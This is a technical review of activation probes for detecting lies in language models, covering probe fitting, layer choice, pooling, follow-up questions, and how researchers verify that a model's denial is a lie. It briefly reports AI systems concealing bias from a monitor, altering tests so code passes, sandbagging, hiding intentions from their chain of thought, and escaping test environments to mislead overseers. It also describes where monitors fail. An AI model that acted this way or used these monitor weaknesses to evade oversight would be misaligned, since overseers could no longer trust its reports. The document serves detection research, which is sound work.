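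Training sets vary greatly in size. The smallest that *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) describes is a single pair, the question "Are you a helpful AI?" answered with "yes" and with "no". Such a pair takes almost no work to make, but any accidental difference between its two examples becomes part of the probe. For *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) assembled 163,016 conversations from 28 sources. They balanced truthful and false statements, controlled for length and number of messages, and estimated that 0.74% of the labels were wrong.

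Training a classifier that only counts words is a simple way to find bad examples. McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, had GPT-4o write their training examples, but its first attempts relied too much on particular words to convey the stakes. They changed the instructions, then used a word-counting classifier to remove examples whose stakes were easy to predict from words such as "minor" or "trivial". If such a classifier does well on a training set, a probe trained on that set may have learned to detect little more than the same words.

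### Recording the activations

To record activations, the developer runs each example through the model without changing its weights and saves the activations at the chosen tokens. This mostly requires storage. An activation of 4,096 numbers at two bytes each takes about 8 kilobytes, so one activation for each of 163,000 examples would take about 1.3 gigabytes. Saving activations for 1,000 tokens at six layers for each example would take about 8 terabytes. Running the finished probe takes little extra compute because the model computes its activations anyway. McKenzie and colleagues estimate that a probe uses about a million times less compute than a separate language model used as a monitor.

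### Fitting a direction

The simplest fitting method is the difference of means. If μ₁ is the average activation of the lies and μ₀ that of the honest examples, the probe's weights are

w = μ₁ − μ₀.

The score of an activation x is the weighted sum w·x, and a natural threshold is the score of the point halfway between the two averages.

Suppose activations had only two numbers. Three honest examples have activations (1, 2), (2, 1) and (1.5, 1.5), which average (1.5, 1.5). Three lies have activations (3, 2), (4, 3) and (3.5, 2.5), which average (3.5, 2.5). The probe's direction is the difference between the two averages, (2, 1). The point halfway between them, (2.5, 2), scores 2 × 2.5 + 1 × 2 = 7, which is the threshold. This probe separates all six examples, but an honest text in a formal style, with activation (2, 4), scores 8 and is wrongly flagged as a lie.

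The second number in this example tracks formality, and the lies in the training set happened to be more formal than the honest texts. Adding two honest formal texts, (2, 4) and (1, 4), moves the honest average to (1.5, 2.5). The averages now differ only in the first number, so the direction becomes (2, 0) and the threshold becomes 5.

| Example | Activation | Original probe (threshold 7) | Retrained probe (threshold 5) |
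|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | (1, 2) | 4 | 2 |
| Honest | (2, 1) | 5 | 4 |
| Honest | (1.5, 1.5) | 4.5 | 3 |
| Lie | (3, 2) | 8 | 6 |
| Lie | (4, 3) | 11 | 8 |
| Lie | (3.5, 2.5) | 9.5 | 7 |
| Honest, formal | (2, 4) | 8 (false alarm) | 4 |
| Honest, formal | (1, 4) | 6 | 2 |

The formal text now passes, but this proves little because the text was used in retraining. A fair test needs a new formal text, such as one at (2, 6), which would score 10 with the original probe and 4 with the retrained one.

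The main alternative is logistic regression, which turns the weighted sum into a probability between 0 and 1:

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w·x + b))).

Training searches for the weights w and offset b that minimise a loss, the average of −ln p over the lies and −ln(1 − p) over the honest examples. A lie with p = 0.9 adds 0.11 to the sum and a lie with p = 0.1 adds 2.3, so the examples that the probe gets badly wrong have the most influence on the weights. Developers usually add a penalty on large weights because activations have thousands of numbers, and many choices of weights can separate a few hundred examples perfectly but fail on new data.

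The false alarm occurred because the training set contained no honest formal texts. A better method of fitting the probe would not have prevented it. On the six original examples, logistic regression with almost no penalty approaches the direction (1, 1) with a threshold of 4, and the formal text scores 6, still above the threshold. In a real model nobody can see which numbers track formality, so this kind of mistake usually appears as a cluster of false alarms on one type of text.

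### Choosing a layer

Developers usually choose the layer by cross-validation. They divide the training examples into, say, five parts, fit a probe on four, score it on the fifth, and rotate until each part has been used for testing. They do this for every layer. Both members of a pair have to stay in the same part, or the probe will be trained on near-copies of its test examples.

Bajwa and Poesio did this for all 32 layers of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open-weight model from Meta. They chose layer 12 for deception, 19 for sycophancy and 20 for high-stakes awareness. They suggest that more complex properties take more layers to compute, since the deception examples differ only in the assistant's described character, whereas a sycophancy probe has to relate the reply to the truth of the user's claim. This is only a plausible guess, because it rests on three behaviours, each tested on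 a different dataset. For deception, the exact layer mattered little, as every layer from 11 to 20 had an AUROC of at least 0.996.

A very high score in the earliest layers is a warning sign. *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (2026) reports AUROCs above 0.98 within the first fifth of the layers in four sizes of Google's Gemma 3. These scores raised the concern that the probes were detecting the system prompt, so the study excluded the first 30% of layers when choosing the best one. The probes may still be detecting the system prompt in later layers, where the scores were even higher, because traces of it can persist there.

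Another mistake is to choose the layer using the final test set. Picking the best of 32 noisy results will make that layer look better than it is.

### Combining token scores

A reply has many tokens, so the developer needs a rule for turning their scores into one. This is called pooling. For a text of n tokens with activations x₁ to xₙ, the three most common rules are:

- Last token: score = w·xₙ
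- Mean: score = (1/n) Σⱼ w·xⱼ
- Attention: score = Σⱼ aⱼ (v·xⱼ), where aⱼ = exp(q·xⱼ) / Σₖ exp(q·xₖ)

In attention pooling, training finds two sets of weights. The weights v score each token for the property, and the weights q determine aⱼ, how much token j's score counts in the weighted average. The aⱼ add up to 1.

Suppose a five-token reply has the token scores 0, 0, 0, 0 and 5, because only the last word is a lie. Last-token pooling gives 5 and mean pooling gives 1. If q·x is 0 for the first four tokens and 2.77 for the last, attention pooling gives the last token a weight of 0.8 and the others 0.05 each, so the score is 4. If the second word were the lie instead, last-token pooling might miss it, but attention pooling could still detect it.

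Last-token pooling needs the least storage, because the developer records one activation per example. That activation contains some compressed information about the preceding text. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) points out that pooling across tokens can recover information that no single position retains. Mean pooling adds no weights to train, but it dilutes a short signal, especially in long texts.

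Attention pooling needs more training data than mean pooling. In McKenzie and colleagues' tests on high-stakes conversations, it was the best rule overall, but only slightly better than the mean, and the mean was better when training data was scarce. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) also found it consistently worse than mean pooling when one class was rare, perhaps because the probe had too few positive examples to learn which tokens to weight. A developer who trains an attention probe should therefore also train a simpler, mean-pooled one and keep that if it does as well.

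### Testing on different data

Bajwa and Poesio tested five probes for each behaviour. They combined the two fitting methods with the three pooling rules, but used attention pooling only with logistic regression. They tested the probes first on held-out examples of the same kind as the training data, then on datasets that differed from it.

The deception probes used two different datasets. In AI Liar, an assistant acting as a salesperson tells an allergic customer that a T-shirt contains no cotton. The answer is identical in the honest and deceptive versions, and only the system prompt determines whether it is true. In Roleplaying, a student explains to a teacher why an assignment is late, and the honest and deceptive answers differ. The high-stakes probes were trained on single messages written by GPT-4o and tested on real conversations with several turns. The sycophancy probes were trained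 on exchanges in which a professor states a belief about, for example, which country a city is in, and tested on exchanges with the same format about arithmetic.

| | Deception | High stakes | Sycophancy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer (of 32) | 12 | 20 | 19 |
| Best AUROC on similar data | 1.000 (three probes tied) | 0.996 (logistic regression, attention) | 0.976 (difference of means, last token) |
| Best AUROC on different data | AI Liar: 0.992 (difference of means, mean). Roleplaying: 0.706 (logistic regression, mean) | 0.774 (logistic regression, mean) | 0.879 (difference of means, last token) |
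| Recall of that probe at a 1% false-positive rate, different data | Roleplaying: 7.8% | 5.1% | 20.0% |

The deception probes did well on AI Liar, which, like the training data, pairs identical replies with different system prompts. They did poorly on Roleplaying, which lacks this design. A developer who had tested only on AI Liar would have overestimated the probes. In the bottom row, the sycophancy probe's AUROC fell by only about 0.1 on arithmetic, but its recall at a 1% false-positive rate fell from 86% to 20%.

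The best pooling rule depended on where the evidence appeared. Evidence of the stakes is spread over a whole conversation, so probes that used every token did best. The sycophantic and candid replies share a template and differ mainly in the last word, such as "Germany" or "Kyrgyzstan", so last-token pooling did best. It might do much worse on natural sycophantic answers, which seldom end with the word that reveals the sycophancy.

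Another weakness of the sycophancy result is that Bajwa and Poesio did not measure how well the probes separate sycophantic from genuine agreement. In 29% of the non-sycophantic training examples, the user is right and the model rightly agrees. They included these examples so that a probe could not identify sycophancy from agreement alone. A probe that detected only agreement would still have an AUROC of about 0.86 (0.71 + 0.29 / 2), because it would rank sycophantic replies above the 71% of non-sycophantic replies that disagree and tie with the other 29%. The best probe clearly beat this on data similar to the training examples. If the arithmetic test has the same share of genuine agreements, the probe's AUROC of 0.879 there is barely better than detecting agreement.

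Other researchers scored higher on the same datasets with 70-billion-parameter models, reaching 0.964 on Roleplaying and about 0.96 on the high-stakes conversations. Bajwa and Poesio think model size is the most plausible reason. But they also cite McKenzie and colleagues, who found that one probe design's score rose only from 0.887 to 0.916 between models of 8 and 70 billion parameters. Size alone is therefore unlikely to explain a gap of about 0.2, and differences in training data or layer choice may have contributed.

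When a probe fails on data that differs from its training data, adding a few examples from the intended setting can help considerably. McKenzie and colleagues found a clear improvement from adding 32 examples. Their artificial examples remained useful even with 256 real ones available, so it is better to use both.

The threshold also needs its own data. Cooney and colleagues set it so that 1% of ordinary chat answers would raise an alarm. Kramár and colleagues chose theirs on validation data that differed from the test data, so that the test would also show whether the threshold still worked under new conditions.

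### Detecting a property and steering the model

Researchers also use probe directions for steering, which means adding a direction to the model's activations while it runs to change its behaviour. The direction that detects lying best may not be the best one to add or subtract.

Bajwa and Poesio found otherwise. They added each direction to the activations of an honest conversation and asked the model whether the assistant in it was deceptive. On their scale, 0 means the answer didn't change and 1 means it changed as much as if the conversation had really been deceptive. On Roleplaying, the strongest push along the difference of means scored 0.35, compared with 0.04 for the same push along the logistic regression direction, even though logistic regression was the better detector. The pattern was the same for high-stakes awareness. For sycophancy, the last-token difference of means detected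 best and the attention direction steered best, but they never steered with the last-token direction, so this exception may not mean much.

A direction that changes the model's judgement may not change its behaviour. The model wrote its own replies on Roleplaying with and without the strongest steering along the difference of means, and a second model rated their deceptiveness at 6.7 out of 10 in both cases.

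The best direction for detecting lying can differ from the best one for steering. Suppose an activation has two numbers and lying raises each by 2. Among honest texts and among lying texts, the numbers vary independently, with standard deviations of 1 and 2. The covariance-adjusted discriminant divides each difference by that number's variance, so it relies less on the noisier number and gives the direction (2, 0.5) instead of (2, 2). If the numbers follow normal distributions, this raises the AUROC from 0.90 to 0.94. But steering along (2, 0.5) moves the second number only a quarter as much as the first, even though lying moves both equally.

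Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, tested a whole range of directions between these two extremes:

w ∝ (Σ + λI)⁻¹ (μ₁ − μ₀),

where Σ is the covariance within the classes, I is the identity matrix and λ controls the adjustment. A very large λ gives the difference of means. On truthfulness and sentiment in three models, the best detectors had AUROCs of 0.96 to 0.98, while the difference of means had 0.60 to 0.89. Steering worked best closer to the difference of means in all six cases. For truthfulness, the best detector changed the model's answers only 21% to 64% as much as the difference of means did, at the same side effect on unrelated text.

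The difference of means is quick to compute but can make a monitor much less accurate. Developers should choose a probe by how well it detects the target behaviour, and test separately whether its direction can change the model's behaviour.

### Asking a follow-up question

A probe can read the model's reply to a question about its original answer, instead of the answer itself. The developer adds a user turn asking "Did you respond truthfully?", followed by the reply "Yes", and the probe scores the activations at that reply. Developers hope that the activations there will represent the model's assessment of its earlier answer in a similar form whatever the topic. Cooney and colleagues let the model generate the yes or no, while Hollinsworth and colleagues usually write it in so that the reply is the same for every conversation.

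They also write in the opposite reply and subtract one score from the other. After an honest answer, "Yes" is true and "No" is false. After a lie, it is the other way round. The contrast score is therefore

contrast = score("Yes") − score("No"),

which should be positive for lies and negative for honest answers. Suppose an honest but formal conversation scores 5 with "Yes" and 7 with "No", and a casual conversation containing a lie scores 3 with "Yes" and 1 with "No". With "Yes" alone, the honest conversation looks more deceptive. The contrasts are −2 and +2, which puts the lie on top. Subtraction removes anything that raises both scores equally, such as formality in this case, but not a bias that affects only one reply.

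The order of subtraction depends on the question. To monitor agents, Hollinsworth and colleagues ask "Did you do anything the user did not ask you to do?", for which "No" is the lie. Their training data includes true and false replies after both honest and dishonest answers, and the labels mark whether the final reply is false. A probe therefore can't succeed by classifying every "Yes" as a lie or by detecting only that the first answer was dishonest.

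Follow-up questions don't help every model. *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026) found that adding one to Llama models greatly improved detection on one dataset and had little or no effect on two others. It made detection worse on all three datasets with Qwen models, an open-weight family from Alibaba. The wording can matter too. Cooney and colleagues compared "Did you lie in the last message" with two questions about honesty and truthfulness. The median balanced accuracy was 0.82 for the first and 0.79 for the others, and the best question varied by model. In Hollinsworth and colleagues' tests on agents with hidden side tasks, changing the question moved a probe's AUROC by up to 0.33 on the smallest Qwen model, but by no more than 0.06 on those with 9 billion parameters or more.

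If the result changes sharply with the wording of the question, the probe probably depends on that wording. A developer should also compare the probe with the probabilities that the model assigns to "Yes" and "No". If these separate lies from honest answers equally well, the probe is unnecessary. Follow-up questions also require extra computation, which doubles if the probe uses a contrast.

### Reading many layers and tokens together

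A probe on one layer misses evidence that is clearer elsewhere in the model. The simplest remedy is to train one probe per layer and average their scores. Hollinsworth and colleagues do this with six layers between 30% and 90% of the model's depth, and would drop any layer whose training loss stayed above 0.6, close to the 0.69 that guessing gives. They also replace each linear probe with a small neural network, which can detect combinations of activations that a weighted sum misses.

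Their covariance probe, adapted from a design by the company Goodfire, reads all the tokens of the final exchange. It joins the activations from the six layers, compresses them to 64 numbers per token, and computes both the average of these numbers and how they vary together:

C = (1/n) Σⱼ (gⱼ − ḡ)(gⱼ − ḡ)ᵀ,

where gⱼ is the compressed activation of token j and ḡ is their average. Consider one reply with the token activations (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and another with (1, −1) and (−1, 1). Both average to (0, 0), so a mean-pooled linear probe can't tell them apart. But the two numbers rise and fall together in the first reply and move in opposite directions in the second, so the covariance between them is +1 in one case and −1 in the other. The probe does not use the order of the tokens, except as far as the activations themselves reflect it.

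The axial probe is a small transformer that reads the same layers and tokens. Each of its four blocks first combines information across tokens, looking only backwards, and then across layers. It makes the fewest assumptions about how the model represents a lie, but has the most weights to train. These are the sizes for Qwen3.5-397B, a large open-weight model:

| Probe | Tokens read | Trained weights |
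|---|---|---|
| Linear, averaged over six layers | One | 24,582 |
| Small neural network, averaged over six layers | One | 6.3 million |
| Covariance | All in the final exchange | 3.2 million |
| Axial | All in the final exchange | 7.3 million |

All four probes are tiny next to the model. The larger demands are storage for the activations, the amount of training data and the search for good settings. Hollinsworth and colleagues tried up to 32 combinations of settings per design on one model and reused the best on other models. Reusing them nearly always worked, but on Kimi K3, another large model, the neural-network probes had an AUROC of 0.917 with the reused settings and 0.946 with better ones. The axial probe compares every token with every earlier one, so doubling the text length roughly quadruples the work of comparing tokens, while the covariance probe's work only doubles.

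Kramár and colleagues found large differences between training runs that started from different random weights, especially for nonlinear probes. They train many probes and keep the one that does best on validation data.

Hollinsworth and colleagues' axial and covariance probes had AUROCs of 0.998 and 0.997 on held-out examples from their own dataset, compared with an average of 0.925 for the single-layer linear probes. That lead mostly disappeared when the probes were used to monitor agents, where all four designs were within 0.05 of each other on most of the larger models. A developer who chose a design by its score on the original dataset would have overestimated how much the extra complexity helps when monitoring agents.

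## Establishing that a model is lying

To train or test a probe for lying, researchers need examples correctly labelled as lies or honest statements, but they often can't tell which is which from the text alone. If a user asks a model whether it has a hidden goal and it answers "No", the answer is a lie if the model believes it has one, and honest otherwise. Researchers therefore need separate evidence of what the model believes before they label its answer a lie. Hollinsworth and colleagues, for example, obtained a denial of the same hidden goal from two model organisms, which are models deliberately trained to have a known fault so that researchers can test detection methods on them. Only one of the two had the goal, so only one of the denials was a lie.

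Nobody can observe a belief directly. Smith and colleagues use a practical definition: a system has a belief to the extent that people can predict its behaviour by assuming that it does. This works fairly well for animals because their goals are seldom in doubt. If a hungry dog takes food from the table only when the room is empty, it probably believes that people would stop it. The definition is harder to apply to language models because researchers don't know which goals, if any, to attribute to them, and a small change to the prompt can change what a model appears to believe. A chatbot also produces only words, so when it contradicts itself, there is often no action to show which statement it believes.

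### What can pass for a lie

According to Smith and colleagues, a model that appears to be deceiving strategically may instead be following a learned reflex, playing a role, or sincerely stating a belief that the prompt has given it.

Smith and colleagues give as an example of a possible reflex a model that Farquhar and colleagues trained in 2025 to summarise loan applications. A second copy of the model read each summary and decided on the loan. Training rewarded the model for favouring certain nationalities, but a monitor penalised any summary that mentioned nationality. The model learned to describe applicants from disfavoured backgrounds more critically, which conveyed the bias without incurring the penalty. It may have planned to conceal the reason for its decisions, or it may only have learned to write harsher summaries for some nationalities, without representing the monitor. Smith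 and colleagues think the reflex is more likely because the training task was so narrow, but would want to investigate before choosing a label.

Researchers can investigate by changing what the audience knows and seeing whether the behaviour changes. A dog may whine at the door as if it needed the toilet, then play in the garden. If it keeps whining at an owner who is clearly sceptical, it has probably just learned that whining opens the door. Researchers could tell the loan model in its prompt that no monitor will read the summary. If the model then mentioned nationality openly, that would suggest it had been hiding nationality from the monitor, while unchanged summaries would fit a reflex like the dog's.

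Role-play is a problem because researchers often use fictional scenes to get models to lie. In one scene from MASK, a 2025 benchmark for honesty, the model plays a secret service agent guarding classified documents under the White House. After a breach, the President asks whether the documents are secure. Gemini 2.5 Pro assured him that they were, but it wrote the answer as fiction, describing how the agent snapped to attention and held the President's gaze. MASK would label this response dishonest. But a novelist who writes a lying character isn't trying to deceive the reader, and Gemini may not have been trying to deceive anyone either.

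Smith and colleagues looked for signs that models recognise these scenes as artificial. They asked four Google models whether they would be likely to see each MASK system prompt in deployment. All except Gemma 3 27B, the smallest, rated most groups of MASK prompts much less plausible than prompts from real applications. The researchers also asked Gemini 2.5 Pro to guess the job of each prompt's author. It often answered AI safety researcher for the MASK prompts but rarely for the real ones. This is only indirect evidence, since the questions may have made Gemini consider whether the scene was real, which it may not have done while playing the agent.

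A prompt can also change what a model believes. Smith and colleagues gave Gemini a system prompt that presented it as Alibaba's Qwen, and Gemini then claimed to be Qwen. It gave up the claim only after extensive interrogation with convincing evidence, or in response to prompts that resembled jailbreaks. When the system prompt instead told it to "pretend" to be Qwen, it gave up the claim after one sentence saying that it could stop role-playing. Both prompts are instructions, so obedience alone doesn't explain the difference. Smith and colleagues conclude that the first prompt probably changed Gemini's belief about its identity. If so, the claim was sincere, though a researcher might label it a lie because it contradicts what Gemini says about itself elsewhere.

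This undermines a common way of labelling lies, which is to establish a model's belief in one conversation and assume the model still holds it in another. Researchers often have little choice, because a model that is keeping up a lie will also lie when asked about it.

### Workarounds and what they leave unsolved

Smith and colleagues consider five ways around these problems. Researchers can read the model's chain of thought, train a known belief into a model, study deception that arises naturally, hope that detectors trained on simple lies also catch strategic ones, or look for knowing falsehoods instead of strategic deception.

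If a model writes in its chain of thought that it intends to deceive the user, there is rarely any doubt that its response should be labeled deceptive. But relying on these statements means labeling any deception that the model didn't write about as honest. Every response labeled deceptive then comes with a statement of intent, so a probe might learn to detect those statements instead of deception. This method will also become less useful if models learn to leave their intentions out of their chain of thought, which OpenAI's tests have shown GPT-6 Astra can do when told to.

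Researchers can try to train a chosen belief into a model, but they still have to test whether the model holds it, just as they would with an ordinary model. One technique is to generate many documents from a fictional world in which some claim is true and train the model on them. Slocum and colleagues found in 2025 that this sometimes fails to implant the belief, especially if the claim is implausible. Training a model to say false things more often may teach it only a reflex. If researchers also train the model to hide what it knows, questioning it no longer shows whether the training worked. Smith and colleagues see more promise in beliefs that affect behaviour in other ways. For example, a model that believes its user is a woman may give different health advice even if it denies knowing the user's gender.

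Natural cases, such as an agent altering a test to make its code pass, are useful because a model's actions can contradict its words. But they are harder to interpret because they have more possible explanations, and many may turn out to be reflexes the model learned in training. In November 2025, Smith and colleagues thought it quite possible that current models did not deceive strategically in natural settings. Hollinsworth and colleagues have since cited incidents from 2026 in which agents escaped their test environments and tried to mislead people, seemingly aware that their overseers would object. Researchers still need to investigate each incident before using it as a labelled example.

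Detectors trained on simple lies might also work on strategic deception. Smith and colleagues don't rule this out, but nobody can check it without confirmed examples of strategic deception, and a developer would want such a check before halting a deployment because of a probe's alarm. For these detectors to work, different kinds of deception would also need to have something in common inside the model. A chess program may often play discovered attacks, in which moving one piece opens a line of attack for another, without having any internal representation of them, because it can find each one through a separate search for a good move. Deception in a language model could be similar, in which case a probe would have no shared pattern to learn.

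Smith and colleagues also propose an experiment that needs no labels for individual lies. Two equally skilled models play a game that rewards lying, and only one of them has access to a lie detector. If the model with the detector wins clearly more than half the games, the detector is useful. The detector might succeed by learning a feature of the game, such as which role a player has, so researchers would have to test it on other games. They also found that current models might struggle to lie in such games without a private scratchpad. A monitor that could read the scratchpad would probably find the lies without a probe.

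### Knowing falsehoods

The remaining workaround is to ask only whether the model said something it believes to be false, whatever it was trying to achieve. Hollinsworth and colleagues built their FIBS dataset on this narrower question. By their definition, a reply contains a knowing falsehood if it asserts at least one statement s for which

Bel_M(¬s | C),

meaning that the model M, given the context C, believes that s is false. The context is everything before the reply, including any written reasoning. A statement can meet this definition and still be true, if the model is mistaken about the facts.

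They accept three kinds of evidence for a belief.

| Evidence | What researchers have to show | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Context | The text before the reply clearly establishes the fact | A log records two failed tests, and the agent reports that all tests passed |
| Neutral questioning | The model gives one answer under pressure, and reliably gives another when researchers change only the pressure | A model agrees with a user that Sydney is the capital of Australia, but otherwise answers "Canberra" |
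| Training | The model performs well on training data that it could only have learned by absorbing the fact | A model organism denies the hidden goal that researchers trained into it |

Hollinsworth and colleagues call a statement a contextual falsehood if the context establishes that the model believes it is false. A reader can label these statements from the transcript alone. All other knowing falsehoods are introspective, and labelling them requires further knowledge about the model. Pseudo-contextual falsehoods are an intermediate case, in which the statement contradicts a fact so well known that any competent model will have learned it in training.

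Contextual falsehoods are much easier to collect in large numbers. Their labels don't depend on the model, so researchers can use the same transcripts to train probes for many models without questioning each one about its beliefs. FIBS therefore consists of contextual and pseudo-contextual examples, while introspective falsehoods serve to test whether the probes generalise. However, the labels are reliable only if the model has taken in the evidence. If a small model overlooks the two failures in the log, its false report is an honest mistake but would still be labelled a knowing falsehood. The estimated labelling error of 0.74% doesn't cover such cases, because Hollinsworth and colleagues compared their labels with those of another model, Claude Fable 5, which judged the transcripts and not the beliefs of the model under test.

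For one introspective test, researchers used neutral questioning, asking each model a multiple-choice question ten times and keeping the question only if all ten answers agreed. They then added a hint that pointed to a different answer and asked again, up to 16 times, until they had both an answer that followed the hint and one that didn't. They discarded questions where the response mentioned the answer key, because that would have given the label away. This left 197 to 601 questions per model.

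Ten matching answers are good evidence of a settled belief, but they don't prove it. They show with 95% confidence only that the model gives that answer at least 74% of the time, by the same calculation as for a monitor's recall. A hint might also change what the model believes, as the Qwen prompt seems to have done with Gemini. Hollinsworth and colleagues reduce this problem by scoring a follow-up question about whether the model would have given the same answer without the answer key. If the model switched answers, "yes" is false even if it now believes the new answer, but it is a lie only if the model knows that the hint made the difference.

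The definition leaves out deceptive intent and misleading statements that are true. Suppose that the two failures in the coding agent's log were in the security tests, and the agent reports only that "all performance tests passed". The user may conclude that the code is ready, but the agent has said nothing false, so a probe for knowing falsehoods shouldn't be expected to flag the report. A follow-up question can sometimes draw out a knowing falsehood, for example if the user asks whether any tests failed and the agent says no. But this works only if someone asks the right question and the agent answers it dishonestly.

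In other respects the definition is too broad for developers concerned with strategic deception, because it includes false statements that a model makes only because a user told it to. It also still doesn't settle how to treat fiction. Smith and colleagues point out that one could count everything a model says in a role as false, even what an honest character says, or argue that fiction is neither true nor false. It is still unclear whether reflexes count as lies, since the model that answers Alice wrongly may have learned that her name changes which answer is right.

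A label also has to cover everything the reply asserts, but MASK checks each reply against a single chosen statement. In one of its scenarios, a visitor asks whether a church's staff know of any rodents there. The model admitted that they did, so MASK marked the reply as honest. However, the model had also made up details, including that the rodents stayed well away from the sanctuary.

### Training models whose hidden beliefs can be checked

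Cooney and colleagues at UK AISI wanted to test detectors on lies caused by training rather than by a prompt. They first examined seven families of open-weight model organisms from earlier research and found limited evidence that most of them believed what their labels assumed.

| Evidence offered for the belief | Model organisms | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| The model shows the trained behaviour | Password Lock, Sandbagging Auditing Games, AuditBench | Whether the model knows about its behaviour |
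| The behaviour extends to words or triggers that were not in the training data | Taboo, Secret Side Constraint, Soft-Trigger | Whether the model holds a belief or has learned a broader reflex |
| The model acts on the belief in new situations where nobody asks about it | Gender Secret | How stable the belief is |

The Taboo models give hints about a secret word without saying it. The word never appeared in their training data, but the hints identify it uniquely, which suggests that the models know it. However, they could also have learned which hints to give without representing the word. Sandbagging Auditing Games says its models "probably don't conceptualise themselves as sandbagging".

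The choice of base model adds to the uncertainty. Many of these organisms use Llama 3.3 70B, whose reports about itself are unreliable. Cooney and colleagues asked the ordinary version, which had no special training, 40 questions about whether it had each of four hidden behaviours. It confessed to each behaviour on 7 or 8 questions, whereas two newer Qwen models did so at most once. If a model often confesses to behaviours it doesn't have, a confession from a trained version is weak evidence that the training instilled a belief.

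Cooney and colleagues therefore designed seven types of organism of their own and trained each on two Qwen models that write out their reasoning, Qwen 3.5 27B and Qwen 3.6 27B. Two types hold a fixed belief about the user's gender, one for each gender. A third deliberately underperforms on mathematics questions in English. Of the other four, one avoids helping with requests that could increase animal suffering, one flatters users who appear to be Anthropic researchers with uncritical feedback, one fabricates citations on AI safety, and one promotes itself over other models. One combination of type and base model did not lie consistently enough, which left 13 organisms.

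To make each organism, the researchers wrote a system prompt describing the hidden behaviour and how to deny it. Claude 4.7 Opus generated about 2,000 questions, some to bring out the behaviour and others to mark its limits, and the researchers added ordinary trivia questions. The base model answered all of them with the system prompt in place, and GPT-5.5 lightly edited the answers for consistency. The researchers then removed the system prompt and trained the base model on the edited answers, including the reasoning. The resulting model behaves as if the prompt were still present.

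When asked to translate "I was very pleased with the trip" into French, the organism that believes its user is a woman reasons that the user is female and chooses the feminine "contente". When asked directly whether the user is male or female, it writes in its reasoning that it knows the user is female and should deny this, then tells the user it has no information. For comparable honest answers, Cooney and colleagues asked about facts the organism has no information about, such as the user's age or hair colour. A detector therefore can't succeed just by treating every denial of knowledge about the user as a lie.

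Cooney and colleagues discarded any answer whose reasoning showed no clear sign of the hidden belief. This check is weak on its own, because a model could learn to write such reasoning without holding the belief. For the gender organisms, the system prompt instructed the model to state in its reasoning that it knew the user's gender, and the training then taught the model to imitate that reasoning. They acknowledge that the reasoning may not reflect the model's internal computation.

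For stronger evidence, they tested whether the beliefs affected answers to new kinds of questions. The gender organisms received tasks where the user's gender was relevant but not asked about. Those based on Qwen 3.5 acted on the trained belief in 60% of cases on average, and those based on Qwen 3.6 in 78%. The mathematics organisms received disguised problems, such as puzzles from a hedge-fund interview, and in 94% of cases they reasoned about underperforming.

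These percentages don't measure how many labels are correct. Even a model that fully held the belief would score below 100%, because it could often give a good answer without using the belief, and the tests don't show how high such a model would score. The tests do make a simple memorised denial a less likely explanation. Cooney and colleagues ran them only on the gender and mathematics organisms, so the labels for the other four types rest mainly on the reasoning check.

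Even the 94% result doesn't settle whether the mathematics organism lies when it denies underperforming. Hollinsworth and colleagues tested a probe on these organisms' denials with the reasoning removed, and its AUROC on this one was only 0.63. They argue that the organism may not believe it has the hidden goal in that context. When they added an example of the hidden behaviour to the conversation, the AUROC rose to 0.93. Both teams' measurements could be right, because the organism may think about underperforming while it solves a problem but have no such belief available when it is asked about its goals without that reasoning.

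Concluding that the label was wrong just because the probe failed would be circular, since anyone could defend a failed detector by blaming its errors on bad labels. Hollinsworth and colleagues had other evidence, including results from activation oracles, which are models trained to explain another model's activations in words. But activation oracles also read the model's internal states, so they may make some of the same mistakes as a probe.

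### Why verified lies are easier to detect

Every test of this kind has a similar circularity. To label a denial as a lie, researchers have to show that the model believes the opposite, which is already a form of lie detection. Test sets therefore leave out lies that no current method can reveal in any setting, and these may be the most dangerous ones.

Suppose a model tells 100 lies and its reasoning reveals 60 of them. Researchers can confirm only those 60. If a monitor that reads the reasoning catches 57 of them, its measured recall is 95%, but it may have caught only 57% of all the lies. Cooney and colleagues also tested a language model that looks for lies by reading the reasoning, and for this reason they attribute its strong performance partly to how they chose the examples.

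Researchers can limit this advantage by hiding the evidence for the label from the detector. The organisms' answers to the user don't reveal the lie, so a detector that reads only those answers gains nothing directly from the reasoning check. But a belief that a model states clearly in its reasoning may also be easier to detect from its activations. Cooney and colleagues leave open whether lies that one method can reveal are generally easier for other methods to detect.

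Labels based on training avoid part of this problem, because the lie doesn't have to show any sign of what the model believes. But researchers have to assume that the training instilled the belief, which the survey of older model organisms put in doubt. Every source of evidence has its own bias, so a detector's results are more convincing if they hold for lies that researchers verified in different ways.

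### How Liars' Bench verifies beliefs

*Liars' Bench* (Kretschmar, Laurito, Maiya and colleagues, 2025), a collection of tests for lie detectors, uses several methods to verify that a model is lying. It includes lies induced by prompts and lies that come from training. The lies vary in their subject, such as a fact about the world or the model itself, and in the model's reason for lying. Lie detectors that had done well elsewhere performed near chance in many of its settings, so the quality of its labels is particularly important.

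One setting, Harm Pressure, uses questions about dangerous biology. The researchers ask each question in several harmless ways to establish what the model believes. They then ask it again with a stated harmful purpose, and if the model now gets it wrong, they label the answer a lie. In an early version, the user said that a correct answer would help to build a bioweapon and demanded a single-letter reply. Smith and colleagues found that Gemma 3 27B often gave a wrong letter and then explained that it was trying to disrupt the user's plan. A model that was trying to deceive the user would be unlikely to admit this. Gemma may have given a wrong letter because it was the closest thing to a refusal that the instructions allowed. Kretschmar and colleagues have since made the prompts less heavy-handed.

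Errors in the underlying questions are another problem. Cooney and colleagues used a model without refusal training to check the source benchmark. The model flagged 20% of questions as having a wrong answer marked as correct, 8% as having several correct or ambiguous answers, and 2% as having no correct answer. Manual checks found a similarly high error rate. In the Harm Pressure examples from Llama 3.3 70B, the checking model flagged a problem with the marked answer in 13% of examples labelled honest and 34% of those labelled lies.

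If all the disputed lies were honest answers, a perfect detector would appear to have a recall of 66%. The true effect is probably smaller, because a model that believes a wrong answer and gives a different one under pressure is still lying, even if the answer it gives is correct. But a model may switch between two defensible answers to an ambiguous question without lying. Cooney and colleagues say they are uncertain how much the errors affect the results.

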